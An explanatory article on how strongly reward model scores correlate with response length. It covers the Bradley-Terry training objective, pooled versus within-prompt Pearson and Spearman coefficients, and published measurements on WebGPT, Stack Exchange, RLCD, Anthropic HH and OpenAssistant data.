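# How strongly reward model scores correlate with response length

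## What a reward model is and why its scores are compared with length

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score, meant to rank responses to that prompt as people would. Developers use these scores to train and steer language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many openly released reward models tend to give longer responses higher scores. Researchers measure this tendency as the correlation between the score and the number of tokens in the response. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, often a short word or part of a longer one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reported strong correlations. They are hard to interpret because longer responses may score higher for being fuller answers, which readers want, or just for being longer.

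### From preference pairs to a score

People can usually recognise a helpful answer but struggle to write down a rule for one, so developers start from comparisons. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with the preferred one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with an Anthropic language model. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and recorded how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

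Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI collected pairs faster by asking each labeller to rank four to nine responses to the same prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

Such labels are noisy. OpenAI's labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The crowdworkers did little fact-checking, and Bai and colleagues noticed that they often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Lambert (2025) adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives offered and may itself be wrong. Lambert also lists verbosity among the biases that can pass from preference data into a model. This is plausible, because labellers who do not check facts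 must judge responses in some other way, and length is easy to see.

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, whose final layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every possible next token. Ouyang and colleagues removed that layer from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and trained the rest to output a single number. Lambert explains that in the most common design today, a small added layer computes the score from the network's internal state at the last token of the response. That state can contain information about length even though the network isn't given a word count.

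Training then adjusts the network so that chosen responses score above rejected ones. The standard recipe rests on a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of a response is exp(r), where r is its score, a line of algebra gives:

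P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The formula uses only the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

For each preference pair, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the human's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point lower. The procedure adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce the average penalty. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to reward differences.

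The arithmetic also shows how a reward model can learn to favour longer responses. Suppose the longer response is the chosen one in 60 of every 100 pairs and the network has learned nothing yet, so every gap is zero and the average penalty is 0.693. Adding about 0.41 to the score of the longer response in each pair cuts the average penalty to 0.673. The gain is small, but length is an easy pattern to learn, and the penalty falls whether labellers wanted more words or the content that came with them.

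### Why raw scores do not compare across models

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the predicted preference. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same preference as scores of 102 and 101. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that the added amount can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted preference, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero point. Bai and colleagues therefore treat individual scores as not directly meaningful and work with differences. Before using their reward model further, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all its scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero.

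Published results show that the scale of reward scores is arbitrary. Singhal and colleagues trained one reward model on question-answering data and another on dialogue data. Answers from the same starting language model averaged −0.45 under the question-answering reward model and 4.4 under the dialogue one, each on its own set of prompts. This difference doesn't show which answers were better, and the researchers warn against comparing rewards across their settings.

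A score gap of 1 means 73% in every reward model only as far as each model's predictions match real choices. Bai and colleagues checked theirs against comparisons kept out of training. The predictions of a model trained on helpfulness data alone matched well, while a model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, meaning that its gaps were too narrow for how often it was right. Scores can therefore spread out more in one model than in another for reasons unrelated to length.

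This rules out the most obvious comparison between two reward models, which is how many points each adds per hundred extra tokens. If one adds 0.5 and the other adds 2, the second model's scores may simply be spread four times as widely overall. A correlation coefficient divides out that spread. It runs from −1 to 1 whatever units the scores are in, so it allows at least a rough comparison between models. In what follows, reward–length correlation means any coefficient that relates scores to lengths, whatever the cause of the relationship.

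### What developers use the scores for

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way. Over many thousands of prompts, this training pushes the language model toward whatever raises the score, including longer responses if length raises it.

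Best-of-N selection does not change the language model. The developer samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models this way, with each picking from 16 candidate answers per question. Only the ranking among answers to the same prompt affects the selection, so it makes no difference if a reward model scores every answer to an essay question above every answer to a trivia question. But if it scores the longest of 16 answers to the trivia question highest, the user gets that answer.

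Developers also filter training data with reward models. In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, a language model writes perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the developer trains the language model further on the best. The developer can keep the top response for each prompt, as in best-of-N selection, or the top-scoring responses from the entire pool. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four responses to each, the second method takes two responses from one prompt and none from another. It compares scores between prompts, which the reward model was not trained to do. If prompts that call for long answers got higher scores overall, this method would favor long answers even if the reward model ranked the responses to each prompt perfectly.

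### The datasets and benchmarks

How a reward model's scores relate to response length depends heavily on the preference pairs it was trained on. Studies often use the same few public datasets, which differ in who wrote the responses, who or what judged them, and how long they are. The averages below come from two research groups and are only roughly comparable.

- Anthropic HH (for "helpful and harmless") is the collection of crowdworker conversations that Bai and colleagues gathered. Its helpfulness part has about 118,000 comparisons, with responses that average 95 tokens.
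- UltraFeedback replaces human judges with an AI. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected four responses to each of about 64,000 instructions from a pool of 17 language models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 score each response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The responses average 305 tokens.
- SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) has 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains the labelling rule: a comment counts as preferred if it appeared later than the other and still earned a higher score from users. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, stresses that people wrote all of these comments, whereas machines wrote the responses in Anthropic HH.
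- WebGPT contains about 19,600 human comparisons between long answers to open-ended questions. The answers average 169 tokens.
- Stack Exchange data pairs up answers to technical questions from the website of that name and takes the one with more upvotes as chosen. Singhal and colleagues used 100,000 pairs, with answers averaging 236 tokens.
- RLCD has no human labels at all. A language model writes both responses to a prompt from Anthropic HH, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and that instruction settles which is rejected. Singhal and colleagues used 40,000 pairs from its helpfulness part, where responses average just 45 tokens.

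Two benchmarks test finished reward models. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a set of prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), it has 2,985 prompts and 5,970 responses. A reward model passes an item if it scores the chosen response higher, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

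RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, is a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instruction-following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Outside that last area, each prompt comes with one chosen response and three rejected ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. Both benchmarks are designed to measure accuracy, but they are also useful for comparing scores with length because they supply a fixed set of responses that many reward models can score.

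### Correlation is not yet bias

Suppose someone asks how to fix a flat bicycle tyre. A short response explains how to take out the old inner tube and fit a new one. A longer response adds that the rider should first feel inside the tyre for the thorn or glass that caused the puncture. The longer response is better, so a good reward model should score it higher. A third response states every step of the second twice in different words, which makes it longer but adds no information. If the score rises again, length alone has caused the rise. This second rise is length bias, a difference in score that length produces while the quality of the answer stays the same. A correlation between score and length over all three responses would not separate the two rises.

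Singhal and colleagues note that length may be a legitimate thing to reward because longer outputs can be more informative. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, allow for this in their definition. They ask only that length not change the score when the correctness of the answer is fixed, and in particular that padding not decide whether a right answer beats a wrong one. To test this, they took grade-school mathematics problems, where a right answer stays right however much text surrounds it, and had a language model rewrite correct solutions of about 171 words into correct solutions of about 477.

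A test of that kind needs specially made responses, whereas a correlation needs only scores and token counts, so it is easier to obtain. But a correlation does not show whether a reward model has a length bias. A model without one will still show a strong correlation on any set of responses where the longer ones really are better. A biased model can show a correlation near zero if the longer responses in the sample happen to be worse and the points added for length offset the points they should have lost for quality.

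## How the correlation is computed and why one model gets different values

The same researchers can report very different reward–length correlations for one reward model. For a model released by the Allen Institute for AI, Fein and colleagues report 0.37 over the responses in RewardBench 2 and −0.06 over responses that they sampled for another set of prompts. The two calculations used different prompts, responses, types of coefficient and ways of combining data across prompts, and each of these differences can change the result.

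To compute the correlation, a researcher chooses prompts, obtains responses to them, measures the length of each response, scores it with the reward model, and calculates a correlation coefficient from the lengths and scores.

### Choosing prompts and responses

How much response lengths vary, and in what way, depends largely on the prompts. In a mixed set that includes trivia questions and requests for essays, lengths differ mostly between prompts. Answers to a uniform set such as GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, are more similar in length.

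Responses come from two kinds of source. One is sampling, in which a language model answers the same prompt many times with some randomness in its choice of words. Singhal and colleagues sampled 8 responses per prompt, and Fein and colleagues sampled 64. Sampled responses come from the same model and differ by chance in wording, detail and correctness. They resemble the responses a reward model scores in best-of-N selection.

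The other source of responses is a benchmark. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used the 5,970 responses in RewardBench, for which many reward models' scores were already public. This takes little work, but the coefficient then partly reflects any link between length and quality in the responses the benchmark's designers chose.

Benchmarks also supply few responses per prompt. RewardBench has two, and a correlation computed from two points can only be +1 or −1, so anyone using it almost has to pool the prompts. RewardBench 2 mostly has four. If length and score are unrelated, the coefficient for a single prompt will typically differ from zero by about 1/√(n − 1) by chance, where n is the number of responses. That is 0.58 for four responses, 0.38 for eight and 0.13 for 64. Averaging over several hundred prompts greatly reduces this error, so even a small average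 correlation can be informative.

### Counting length

Singhal and colleagues measured length in tokens, while Huang and colleagues used characters. The choice should matter little in ordinary English prose, because the two counts rise together. *PIKA* (2025), which presents a synthetic training dataset, reports responses of around 5,000 characters, or about 1,300 tokens, which is roughly four characters per token.

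The ratio is less stable for computer code, mathematical notation and many languages other than English, where a token often covers fewer characters. A code response can therefore have more tokens than a prose response but fewer characters. Language models also split text into tokens differently, so the same response may have different token counts under two reward models. Character and word counts don't vary in this way, so they are convenient for comparing many reward models on the same text.

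Whatever the unit, the reward model must receive all the text that the researcher counts. If the software cuts off long inputs, the words beyond the cut add to the measured length but cannot affect the score. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) set the limit at 4,096 tokens and checked that it cut nothing from their main diagnostic set, where the longest input had 3,746 tokens.

### The two coefficients

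The Pearson coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line. For responses with lengths L_i and scores s_i,

Pearson = Σ(L_i − L_mean)(s_i − s_mean) / √(Σ(L_i − L_mean)² × Σ(s_i − s_mean)²)

where Σ means adding up over all the responses. The top line is positive if responses of above-average length tend to have above-average scores. The bottom line divides out the spread of the lengths and the spread of the scores.

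The Spearman coefficient uses the same formula after replacing each length and each score by its rank: 1 for the smallest, 2 for the next, and so on. Without ties this simplifies to

Spearman = 1 − 6Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between the two ranks of response i and n is the number of responses.

Pearson and Spearman can differ noticeably. Suppose five responses have 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens and score 0, 1, 1.6, 1.9 and 2. The score rises at every step, so Spearman is exactly 1. Pearson is only 0.76 because the score rises steeply at first and then levels off instead of following a straight line. One extremely long response can also shift Pearson a lot, whereas in Spearman it is merely the last in the ranking. Another advantage of Spearman is that it does not change when the scale of the scores is stretched or squeezed, as long as their order stays the same. The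 advantage of Pearson is that it reflects how large the differences are, which ranks discard.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

A larger difference comes from how the researcher combines prompts. A pooled correlation is a single coefficient computed over the responses to all prompts at once. A within-prompt correlation starts with a separate coefficient for each prompt, computed over several responses to it, and then averages those coefficients. The two can even have opposite signs. Take two prompts with three responses each:

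| Prompt | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1.2 |
| A | 100 | 1.0 |
| A | 150 | 0.8 |
| B | 350 | 3.2 |
| B | 400 | 3.0 |
| B | 450 | 2.8 |

Within each prompt, the score falls by 0.2 for every 50 extra tokens. Each prompt's points lie on a downward-sloping straight line, so the Pearson correlation is −1 for both prompt A and prompt B, and the within-prompt correlation is also −1.

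When the six responses are pooled, the mean length is 250 and the mean score is 2. The products in the numerator of Pearson's formula add up to 860. The squared deviations add up to 145,000 for length and 6.16 for score, and the square root of their product is about 945, so Pearson is 860/945, or about 0.91. For Spearman, the squared rank differences add up to 16, which gives 1 − 96/210, or about 0.54. Spearman is lower because the wide gap between the two groups counts as only one step in the ranking.

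For each prompt in this example, the reward model scores the shorter response higher, but its pooled correlation is strongly positive because prompt B has both longer responses and higher scores. The 860 in the top line is the sum of 900 from the difference between the prompts and −40 from the differences within them.

The same split works for any set of responses. Let b_L be the share of the variation in length that lies between prompts, and b_s the same share for scores. Then

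pooled = between × √(b_L × b_s) + within × √((1 − b_L)(1 − b_s))

Here "between" is the correlation between the prompts' average lengths and their average scores, and "within" is the correlation between length and score after subtracting each prompt's averages from its responses. If every prompt has the same number of responses, the formula is exact for Pearson correlation when "within" is a single coefficient computed over all the responses, and usually close when "within" is an average of the coefficients for each prompt. In the example, about 93% of the variation in length and 97% of the variation in score is between prompts, so the within-prompt correlation contributes little to the overall correlation.

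The scores of real reward models also vary a lot between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated that differences between prompts made up 0.34 to 0.64 of the variation in scores for six models on HelpSteer2, a public set of responses with human ratings. The share was about zero for the human ratings of the same responses, which means raters did not systematically rate responses to some prompts higher than responses to others. Removing the effect of length from the scores lowered the share by only 0.01 to 0.05 in five of the six models. Score differences between prompts pull a pooled correlation toward zero if they are unrelated to length and push it away from zero if they go along with length, so the pooled correlation can be weaker or stronger than the correlation within prompts.

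### What the training leaves open

Training on preference pairs leaves each prompt's zero point arbitrary, which is a deeper problem for the between-prompt part. In the example, subtracting 2 from all three scores for prompt B changes no gap within a prompt, but it lowers pooled Pearson from 0.91 to −0.26. Subtracting 4 lowers it to −0.99. The original reward model and both shifted versions fit the training data equally well.

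Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, make a similar observation about a related measure, the weight on length in a linear formula that predicts the score from length and other features. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes this weight, but it does not change the language model that ideal reinforcement learning on those scores would produce. They therefore recommend a centred version, which such shifts cannot affect. They also stress that the weight depends as much on the set of responses as on the reward model. The same is true of a correlation, so a coefficient quoted without its response set is hard to interpret.

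The pooled value is still useful when developers compare scores across prompts, as some do when they filter training data. If a developer kept the three highest-scoring responses from the table above, all three would come from prompt B, and their average length would be 400 tokens, compared with 250 for the whole pool. The pooled correlation of 0.91 describes that outcome well.

In practice, the differences between prompts in average reward score evidently carry some information about quality, although pairwise training does not require them to. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top-scoring 30% of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the reward model's average for that prompt, estimated from separately generated responses. The subtraction made the selected responses worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness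 scale from 0 to 4.

### Why best-of-N selection depends on the within-prompt value

Best-of-N selection ranks only responses to the same prompt, so the between-prompt part of the pooled correlation doesn't affect it. In the example, the pooled correlation is 0.91, but best-of-N selects the shortest response to each prompt (50 tokens for prompt A and 350 for prompt B).

The within-prompt coefficient also gives a rough estimate of how much longer the highest-scoring of 64 responses will be than average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If length and score are also linearly related, the winner's expected excess length, in standard deviations of length, is 2.3 times the Pearson coefficient. For example, if the responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, a within-prompt coefficient of 0.10 makes the winner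 about 23 tokens longer than average, and a coefficient of 0.32 makes it about 73 tokens longer. Using a pooled coefficient in this calculation could give the wrong amount or the wrong direction.

### Five reward models measured both ways

Fein and colleagues measured the difference on five real reward models. They held back 512 of the 805 varied instructions in AlpacaEval, a public set for testing chat models, and collected 64 candidate responses to each. Across the models, the average size of the correlation was 0.316 when pooled and about 0.10 within prompts.

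By the formula above, a within-prompt correlation of that size can contribute at most roughly 0.10 to the pooled value. Most of the 0.316 must therefore come from differences between prompts. Prompts with longer responses also tended to have higher-scoring ones, or lower-scoring ones for a model with a negative correlation. Fein and colleagues conclude that the pooled value is a poor guide to best-of-N selection.

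They also ran the within-prompt measurement on 807 GSM8K questions, again with 64 responses each, sampled from a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. The reward models were an older OpenAssistant model built on the language model DeBERTa, the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) model, and three Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Llama and Qwen language models. The table gives the average within-prompt Pearson coefficients.

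| Reward model | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| AllenAI, Llama, 8 billion parameters | −0.061 | +0.030 |
| Skywork, Llama, 8 billion | +0.134 | +0.022 |
| Skywork, Qwen, 8 billion | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork, Qwen, 0.6 billion | +0.088 | −0.024 |

Changing the prompts reordered the models. The Skywork model built on Llama has the second-highest value on AlpacaEval but is close to zero on GSM8K. Three of the five values change sign, although −0.005 is too small to distinguish from zero. The other values are probably not due to chance, because with 64 responses per prompt and hundreds of prompts, the random error in the average should be about 0.005, or somewhat more if the true relation varies between prompts.

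The summary figure of 0.10 for AlpacaEval averages the absolute values of the five correlations, so it doesn't show whether each model favors longer or shorter responses. With the signs kept, the average is 0.08. By the rough calculation above, with a spread of 100 tokens, best-of-64 selection with the DeBERTa model would pick responses about 39 tokens longer than average, while selection with the AllenAI model would pick responses about 14 tokens shorter than average.

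On GSM8K, the average absolute correlation is 0.076, which is not representative of any of the five models. DeBERTa's is nearly 0.3, almost four-fifths of the sum of the absolute values, while the other four are within 0.03 of zero. Huang and colleagues also summarise 33 reward models by an average absolute Spearman coefficient, 0.293, although some of those models favoured shorter responses.

Even a signed average can hide opposite effects, since each number in the table is an average over hundreds of prompts. A reward model that favoured long answers to requests for advice and short answers to factual questions could have an average correlation near zero. Publishing the spread of the coefficients across prompts would reveal this, and would take little extra work once the coefficients have been computed.

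Pooled and within-prompt correlations can also change separately. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined the same five models after a correction that cut the average pooled correlation on AlpacaEval to 0.037. They found that four of the models had negative within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval, while all five had positive within-prompt correlations on GSM8K.

### Measures that do without a coefficient

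Some studies instead report length heuristic accuracy, the percentage of preference pairs in which the longer response is the chosen one. This is the accuracy of always picking the longer response, so 50% means that the labels favour neither longer nor shorter responses. Computing it requires only labelled pairs, not a reward model. It shows whether the training data favour longer responses overall, but not how much longer the chosen responses are or why labellers preferred them.

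It is also a poor predictor of the reward model's correlation. Singhal and colleagues computed it for three datasets and set it beside the within-prompt Pearson coefficient of a reward model trained on each:

| Dataset | Length heuristic accuracy | Within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 |

WebGPT's labels favour longer responses the least, but its reward model has the strongest correlation with length. The correlation can be converted to a percentage to compare the two columns. If lengths and scores jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.72 means that the longer of two responses gets the higher score about 76% of the time. The labels favoured the longer response in under 56% of pairs. The comparison is loose, because the correlation comes from responses sampled from a language model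 and the label percentage comes from the dataset's own pairs. But the gap of 20 points suggests that the reward model's scores tracked length more closely than the labels did.

Singhal and colleagues found a further sign of this by sorting the training pairs by how confidently the reward model got them right or wrong. The chosen response was usually the longer one in pairs the model got confidently right and the shorter one in pairs it got confidently wrong. Length heuristic accuracy is therefore informative about the reward model when it is compared across these groups.

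*PIKA* applies the same idea to a reward model's own choices, using 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. The pooled correlation between length and score was 0.31, but the reward model's preferred response was the longest of the five for only 30.8% of prompts, and preferred responses were on average 7.5% longer than rejected ones. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor, which seems fair, though the longest response still won about 1.5 times as often as the 20% expected if length and score were unrelated. Because this percentage compares candidates for the same prompt, it is relevant to best-of-N selection in a way that the pooled correlation is not. However, it counts only how often the longest response wins, so a reward model that always picked the second-longest would score zero.

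The remaining measure splits a reward model's accuracy by whether the chosen response is the longer or shorter of the pair. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) did this on RewardBench in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, leaving out 500 pairs they needed for tuning. They measured length in characters.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the chosen response is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter |
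|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (7 billion parameters) | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| GRM (2 billion) | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| INF (70 billion) | 96.7% | 95.7% |

FsfairX made more than four times as many mistakes when the better response was the shorter one. This is closer to evidence of error than any correlation, because the benchmark labels the better response in each pair. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap, since GRM and INF judged the pairs with a shorter better response almost as well as the other pairs.

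An even split is weaker evidence, because a reward model can add points for length and still get every pair right if the better response is better by enough to outweigh them. Such a model would show no gap on an easy benchmark but could still favour the longer of two responses of nearly equal quality. The split also requires trustworthy labels, so it can't be used for most sampled responses.

Shinoda and colleagues used a different measure for sampled responses. Each reward model scored five responses per prompt, and they recorded how often the highest-scoring response was longer than the lowest-scoring one. This happened in 63.2% of pairs for FsfairX, 54.9% for GRM and 50.8% for INF. GRM gave the longer response the higher score somewhat more often than not, even though its accuracy was almost the same on both kinds of benchmark pair. Because these responses had no labels, it is impossible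 to tell from the 54.9% whether the longer ones were better.

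## Reward models trained on a single preference dataset

The source of a reward–length correlation is easiest to find in a reward model trained on one dataset, because a single set of labels must account for it. Most measurements of such models date from 2023 and 2024, when researchers often trained reward models of about 7 billion parameters on one public dataset. Many developers have since moved to large mixtures of datasets, so the older values are mainly evidence about the datasets, not current reward models.

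### WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD

Singhal and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of these three datasets, starting from LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. They stopped training when accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, usually after one or two passes through the data. They then measured the within-prompt correlation on held-out prompts, using sampled responses of up to 256 tokens. The table lists the coefficients and length heuristic accuracies given earlier, along with the size of each training set and the accuracy of each reward model.

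| Dataset | Training pairs | Length heuristic accuracy | Reward model accuracy | Within-prompt Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 18,000 | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange | 100,000 | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 40,000 | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

These correlations are strong. Squaring a Pearson coefficient gives the share of the variation in score that a straight-line relation with length accounts for. That share is roughly half among responses to the same WebGPT question, 45% for RLCD and 30% for Stack Exchange.

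The WebGPT reward model picks the preferred answer only 6 percentage points more often than a rule that always picks the longer one. The margin is 10 points for the Stack Exchange model and 17 for the RLCD model.

The Stack Exchange correlation of 0.55 may be low partly because of the 256-token limit. The sampled answers to its prompts averaged 203 tokens, compared with 100 for WebGPT and 59 for RLCD, so many of them probably reached the limit and had similar lengths. A narrower spread of lengths lowers the correlation even if the reward model adds the same number of points per token. For example, halving the spread reduces a correlation of 0.72 to about 0.46 if nothing else changes. The lower correlation is therefore not enough to conclude that training on Stack Exchange labels makes a reward model rely less on length.

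### Why the weakest imbalance went with the strongest correlation

WebGPT can combine the smallest label imbalance with the largest coefficient partly because a correlation measures how much length moves the score relative to everything else that moves it. Suppose the score is the sum of two unrelated parts, one that rises in a straight line with length and has a standard deviation of a, and one that reflects everything else and has a standard deviation of b. Then

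Pearson = a / √(a² + b²)

A reward model with a and b both equal to 0.2 has a coefficient of 0.71. One with a equal to 0.5 and b equal to 1 has a coefficient of 0.45, although it adds more than twice as many points for the same difference in length. A reward model that had learned only to score longer responses slightly higher would have a coefficient of 1.

Training on noisy labels can produce something close to that extreme. Suppose labellers chose the longer response in 55.7% of pairs and the network can use only length to predict their choices. The penalty is then lowest when the longer response scores about 0.23 points higher in every pair. This small gap correctly reflects the labels, but it ranks the longer response first every time. A reward model can therefore rank longer responses higher much more often than labellers did, even when it has fit the labels correctly.

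The course of training suggests that WebGPT is such a case. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses in every training pair over several passes through the data. In all three datasets, most gaps stayed near zero, so the reward models learned little from most pairs. The WebGPT gaps varied the least. The researchers conclude that strong length correlations arise when a reward model cannot find clear features in most of its training data, which corresponds to a small b in the formula.

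RLCD fits this account less well, because its reward model is right 80% of the time and still has a correlation of 0.67. This may be because of how the data was made. An instruction to be unhelpful may make a response both worse and shorter. In that case, the features that identify the rejected response would also correlate with length. The two parts of the score would then be related, and learning more about content would not weaken the correlation. This is a guess, but it would also help explain why most of the correlation remained when the researchers balanced the lengths in the training pairs.

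The amount of training data may also affect the correlation, which falls from 0.72 to 0.67 to 0.55 as the number of training pairs rises from 18,000 to 40,000 to 100,000. However, three datasets would fall into that order by chance one time in six, and these three also differ in subject, labelling method and response length.

### A negative correlation from harmlessness labels

In the harmlessness part of Anthropic HH, crowdworkers compared responses to prompts that often invite something dangerous or offensive. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on this data. Its accuracy was 68%, and the within-prompt correlation between score and length was about −0.3. This is a moderate negative correlation, although they describe it as no length correlation. By the bell-curve conversion used above for WebGPT, the longer of two responses gets the higher score about 40% of the time.

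The researchers suggest that a likely reason for the correlation is that short responses, such as refusals, are often harmless. If someone asks how to break into a neighbour's wireless network, a one-sentence refusal contains no instructions, while a 200-token response is more likely to contain some. Crowdworkers who choose the safer response will therefore often choose the shorter one. One could test this directly by removing the refusals and checking whether the correlation disappears.

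When the same research group used much the same method with different labels, the sign of the correlation between score and length changed. The exact mechanism is unclear, but this is evidence against the idea that these reward models simply give long text high scores.

### Anthropic HH

The coefficients for reward models trained on HH are lower than those for WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on HH, scored 4,000 responses from a language model, and plotted the scores against length on a logarithmic scale. They describe the correlation in the plot as strong, but the coefficients they report for the HH evaluation data are more modest. The table lists these coefficients by the language model each setup was built on.

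| Language model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| LLaMA | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Length accounts for only about 15% of the variation in scores at the highest of these correlations, and about 3% at the lowest. The Pearson and Spearman coefficients barely differ, so a few extremely long responses are unlikely to explain the correlations.

It is harder to tell why the three setups differ. Shen and colleagues generally used the same base model for the reward model and the language model that wrote the responses, so the differences could come from the scoring, the responses or both.

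HH combines helpfulness and harmlessness labels, which could make these values lower than the WebGPT one. If harmlessness labels alone produce a correlation of about −0.3, adding them to helpfulness labels should lower the correlation. The coefficients also appear to be pooled, so score differences between prompts may have diluted them.

Shen and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of length. They trained the main reward model together with a much smaller one, fitting their combined output to the preference labels. They added random noise to the smaller model's input to obscure the meaning of the words but preserve the length of the text, so that this model would learn the length pattern and the main one would not need to. They discarded the smaller model after training. The Pearson coefficient fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.15 for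 Alpaca. Most of the correlation remained, either because the method captured only part of the length pattern or because some of the pattern reflects the content of longer responses.

A study from 2026 shows what the same labels do to newer language models. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on 30,000 HH pairs, starting from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. In their test set of about 5,000 pairs, the chosen response was the longer one 58% of the time. They split the accuracy of each reward model accordingly:

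| Reward model | Accuracy when the chosen response is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 80.9% | 47.6% |

When the labellers had chosen the shorter response, the Gemma reward model did slightly worse than a coin toss.

We can also use these accuracies to calculate how often each reward model scored the longer response higher. A model does this when it is right about a pair whose chosen response is longer or wrong about a pair whose chosen response is shorter. For the Qwen model, the share is 0.58 × 80.7% + 0.42 × 43.1%, or about 65%. For Gemma it is about 69%. If lengths and scores followed a bell-shaped distribution, those shares would correspond to correlations of about 0.45 and 0.56 between responses to the same prompt. These rough estimates suggest that newer base models still learn a considerable preference for length from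 HH, and that the pooled coefficients of 2023 may have understated it.

Zhao and colleagues then fitted a curve that predicts the score from length alone and retrained each reward model so that its scores no longer correlated with that prediction. After retraining, the Qwen model's accuracy was 73.6% on pairs with a longer chosen response and 65.7% on the others. By the same calculation, it now scored the longer response higher in about 57% of pairs, almost exactly as often as the labellers chose it. Overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.8%. The extra preference for length had contributed almost nothing to accuracy on the test set because it helped on pairs with a longer chosen response, which were more common, but hurt about as much on the others.

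### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant is a collection of more than 10,000 branching conversations in which people wrote the messages and ranked alternative replies. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept only the English conversations and turned every ranking into pairs, so a prompt with four ranked replies gave six comparisons. They used the resulting 22,065 examples to train a reward model from Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA.

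The chosen response was the longer one in 66% of the test pairs, a larger imbalance than in WebGPT, Stack Exchange, RLCD or HH. The ordinary reward model had a pooled Pearson coefficient of 0.45 and an accuracy of 70.1%. The researchers also report rank coefficients of 0.34 for Spearman and 0.42 for Kendall, which is based on how many pairs of responses have the same order in both rankings. These two labels are probably swapped, since Kendall's coefficient is normally smaller. Either way, both rank coefficients are positive, so the correlation does not depend on assuming a linear relationship.

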